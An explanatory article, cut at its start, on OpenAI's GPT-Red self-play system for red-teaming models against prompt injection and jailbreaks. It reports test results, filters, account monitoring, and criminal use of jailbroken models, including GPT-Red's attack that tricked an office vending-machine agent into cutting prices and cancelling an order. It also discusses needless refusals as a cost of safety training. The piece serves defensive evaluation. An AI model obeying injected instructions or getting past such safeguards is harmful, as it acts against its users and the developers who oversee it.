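6. The program updates both models.

Without the validity check, GPT-Red might learn to win by rewriting the user's own instructions, which a stranger sending an email can't do. The defender must also finish its task, because otherwise it could avoid every injection by refusing to open any email.

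GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaking, though less than on prompt injection. In the jailbreaking rounds, a judge scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for something such as a translation, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer.

OpenAI used about as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

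### Why the attacker needs varied opponents

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If one trick reliably beats the only opponent, the attacker has little incentive to find another, and the defender trains against little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore added more defenders, including some robust to different kinds of attack, so the attacker had to probe each one for its particular weakness.

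To check that this worked, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

Continuing to train the defenders also helped. The attacker's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to resist one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. An attacker trained against a fixed defender got better against that defender but worse against others.

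A smaller experiment compared three ways to train a defender: against a fixed attacker model, against the same kind of attacker with a tool for testing its attacks, and by self-play. Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out prompt injections. This is better evidence for the method than comparing successive GPT models, which differ in many other ways.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

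Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's prompt injections by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, sent through chat | little: similar tasks, same attacker | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
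| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | little: a known type of attack | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, GPT-5.1 only 5.2% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | stronger attacks or unfamiliar tasks | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red in scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest | the scenarios | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same contest | the scenarios and the attackers | none succeeded |

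GPT-5.6 is clearly more robust than its predecessors, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. The 0.05% figure comes from familiar kinds of task, while between 11% and nearly half of the attacks still worked in the held-out tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) draws the same contrast between attacks sent through chat and those arriving through tools and outside content. The perfect score on human attacks is less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for other models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

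OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, explains in a section added in August that the rates for GPT-Red's own attacks are also per attempt. These rates can't be compared with the 84% of contest scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would need 17 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. At 0.05%, the attacker would need about 1,400.

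Wallace and colleagues did not report training a second GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks, so we can't credit all of the improvement to those attacks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also helped train some of the models in the comparison. Still, the jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is probably due mostly to training on GPT-Red's attacks, because those figures are for a type of attack that GPT-Red discovered and OpenAI then trained against.

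### The cost in usefulness

A model can resist attacks by becoming less capable or refusing needlessly. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says it tested for this and found normal capabilities unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for capabilities or needless refusals.

In OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 avoided needless refusals on 91.7% of harmless biology requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 98.9%. On the most dangerous biology requests, the share of safe responses fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. So GPT-5.6 Sol did not become more cautious about biology. These figures don't show whether it ignores legitimate instructions in emails or web pages more often than GPT-5.5 did.

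The protections around the model have a clearer drawback. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but acknowledges that they also get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It doesn't say how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

### Does the robustness carry over to jailbreaks?

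Three months after the GPT-Red announcement, Ma and colleagues reported that an agent using RedDarwin's library had jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 test goals, with at most four queries per goal. This is consistent with OpenAI's results because the GPT-Red attacks used to train GPT-5.6 were prompt injections, which teach a model to ignore instructions from sources it should not obey. RedDarwin's requests came from the user, whom the model should normally obey, so the model had to recognize that the request itself was harmful.

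OpenAI's own tests also suggest that the training did little to improve resistance to jailbreaks. With the safeguards outside the model turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attackers that adapt over several turns about as well as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, again found the model about as robust to jailbreaks as recent models. RedDarwin had another advantage on Sol because its attacks had evolved partly against Luna, and Ma and colleagues think the two models may share weaknesses.

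Test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest that training a model on some jailbreaks can also make it more robust to others. Astra, released in September 2026, was tested in two ways. The first test used a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. Astra refused most of these, but the comparison with older models is unfair because the attackers had written the prompts to beat those models. In the second test, the attackers could adapt to Astra's replies and were unlike the ones OpenAI had trained against. Astra still did better than its predecessors.

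Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection, where attacks are hidden in outside content, also rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, an 18-fold drop in failures. OpenAI reports fewer needless refusals too, so the gains don't seem to come from refusing everything.

But OpenAI designed the attackers in both jailbreak tests, and those attackers may resemble one another in ways the company hasn't noticed. A stronger test would compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on the agent's attacks. Outside researchers would attack both copies with methods the developer had never seen, using the same goals and query budget, and let the attacks evolve against each copy. Running RedDarwin that way would show whether the training makes new attacks harder to find or only blocks old ones. The researchers would also need to include harmless requests and report prompt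 injections and jailbreaks separately.

### Filters and the agent's range of disguises

Developers can also add protections outside the model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, even a prompt telling the model to refuse common harmful requests lowered one attack's success rate by 29 percentage points. Companies with more resources use filters. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reads the response and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for checking.

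A filter on responses takes away much of the benefit of a large attack library. A cipher or a cover story may get past the target model, but if the answer comes back in plain language, the filter checks the same harmful content whichever disguise was used. The agent may also be unable to distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by the filter, which leaves it less to learn from a failed attempt. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

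On difficult test cases, OpenAI's system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. Suppose an attack fools the model 80% of the time and the filter misses 5.2% of the harmful answers, as in the biology tests. If these failures are independent, each attempt has about a 4% chance of success, but 20 attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI tested the whole system with the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found. The search used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on standard AI chips. OpenAI measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, the jailbroken model could complete.

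| GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's abilities, so the fall to 10% shows the effect of the safeguards. The safeguards probably work better because the tasks are long and can take hundreds of steps. If a filter had an independent 2% chance of stopping the attacker at each step, the attacker would finish a 100-step task 13% of the time. The final 0% is less informative, because OpenAI made the fixes after seeing this attack.

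The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was more successful, finding universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute's testers could see the filter's reasoning and exact policy, and got immediate feedback on how it classified each message. Real attackers don't have this information, so they would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

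### Account monitoring, limits and persistence

Account monitoring is meant to stop an agent from trying repeatedly. OpenAI's systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations and can send an account for automated or human review. The company may then restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can become more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, so failed attempts can make later ones harder.

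A limit on attempts should hurt brute-force searches most. Automated sessions on Crucible, Dreadnode's puzzle site, averaged 472 attempts, so a cap of ten per account would force an attacker to use many accounts. The same cap would not have stopped RedDarwin's agent on Sol, which had done most of its work in advance on other models and never needed more than four queries per goal.

An attacker can also practice on a copy of its target. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 to sell for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order. Because GPT-Red had practiced on the simulation, limiting attempts on the real agent would have done little to prevent the attack.

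OpenAI's description of its account enforcement includes no test results. A useful test would run an attack agent against a live account system and measure how many goals it achieved before losing access, and how much having extra accounts helped.

Checking identity also takes away an attacker's ability to invent a good reason for a request. OpenAI lets verified security professionals and approved biology organizations do some work it blocks for other users, while continuing to monitor them.

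None of these protections applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

### Releasing attack tools or withholding them

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. According to the announcement, separating it from the company's public models keeps its malicious skills away from attackers. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the decision as a refusal to release a tool that works too well.

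Releasing GPT-Red would be risky, since it found working attacks on all the earlier GPT-5 models. But withholding it means outsiders can't use it to test other companies' models or repeat OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI has taken a different approach with Promptfoo, which it owns and keeps open source.

Some attack tools are more dangerous to publish than others. A cipher from a public library adds little to what a criminal can already find, and small companies benefit from a free way to test their products. A collection of attacks that evolved against current models is riskier, particularly if the attacks need so few attempts that account limits hardly matter. Ma and colleagues intend their skills for authorized research but acknowledge that the skills could help people obtain harmful content. Giving the affected companies time to respond before publishing the strongest attacks would reduce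 that risk and preserve much of the research value.

A jailbreak also matters less if the attacker can get the same help from a model that doesn't refuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September 2026 comparison in which Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse to six models. A judge model counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, giving such answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

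Each prompt was a single message that no agent revised after a refusal, so the figures show what a person might get on the first try. A persistent attacker could do much better on any of the models. Scale also sells red teaming to AI companies. Even so, a gap between 44% and less than 1% is large enough to take seriously.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects no one by refusing to explain an ordinary security tool, because attackers will use a more permissive model while honest developers lose help. That argument is weaker for difficult attacks than for basic requests, because the best closed models may still have abilities that open ones lack, which gives criminals a reason to jailbreak them.

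### Documented misuse

Criminals use jailbroken commercial models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises openly to cybercriminals and, according to ThreatDown research, resells jailbroken access to Grok.

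Some misuse seems to take little skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with such prompts, while the AI agents did most of the work. Oathout and colleagues describe a larger case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organizations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, but the group had automated the hacking rather than the search for a jailbreak.

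There appears to be no publicly documented case of criminals using an attack agent to find a jailbreak. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators can show that a service resells a jailbroken model without learning who found the jailbreak or how. A seller also needs only one universal jailbreak to serve every customer until the developer blocks it, so a single automated search could enable many cases of misuse.
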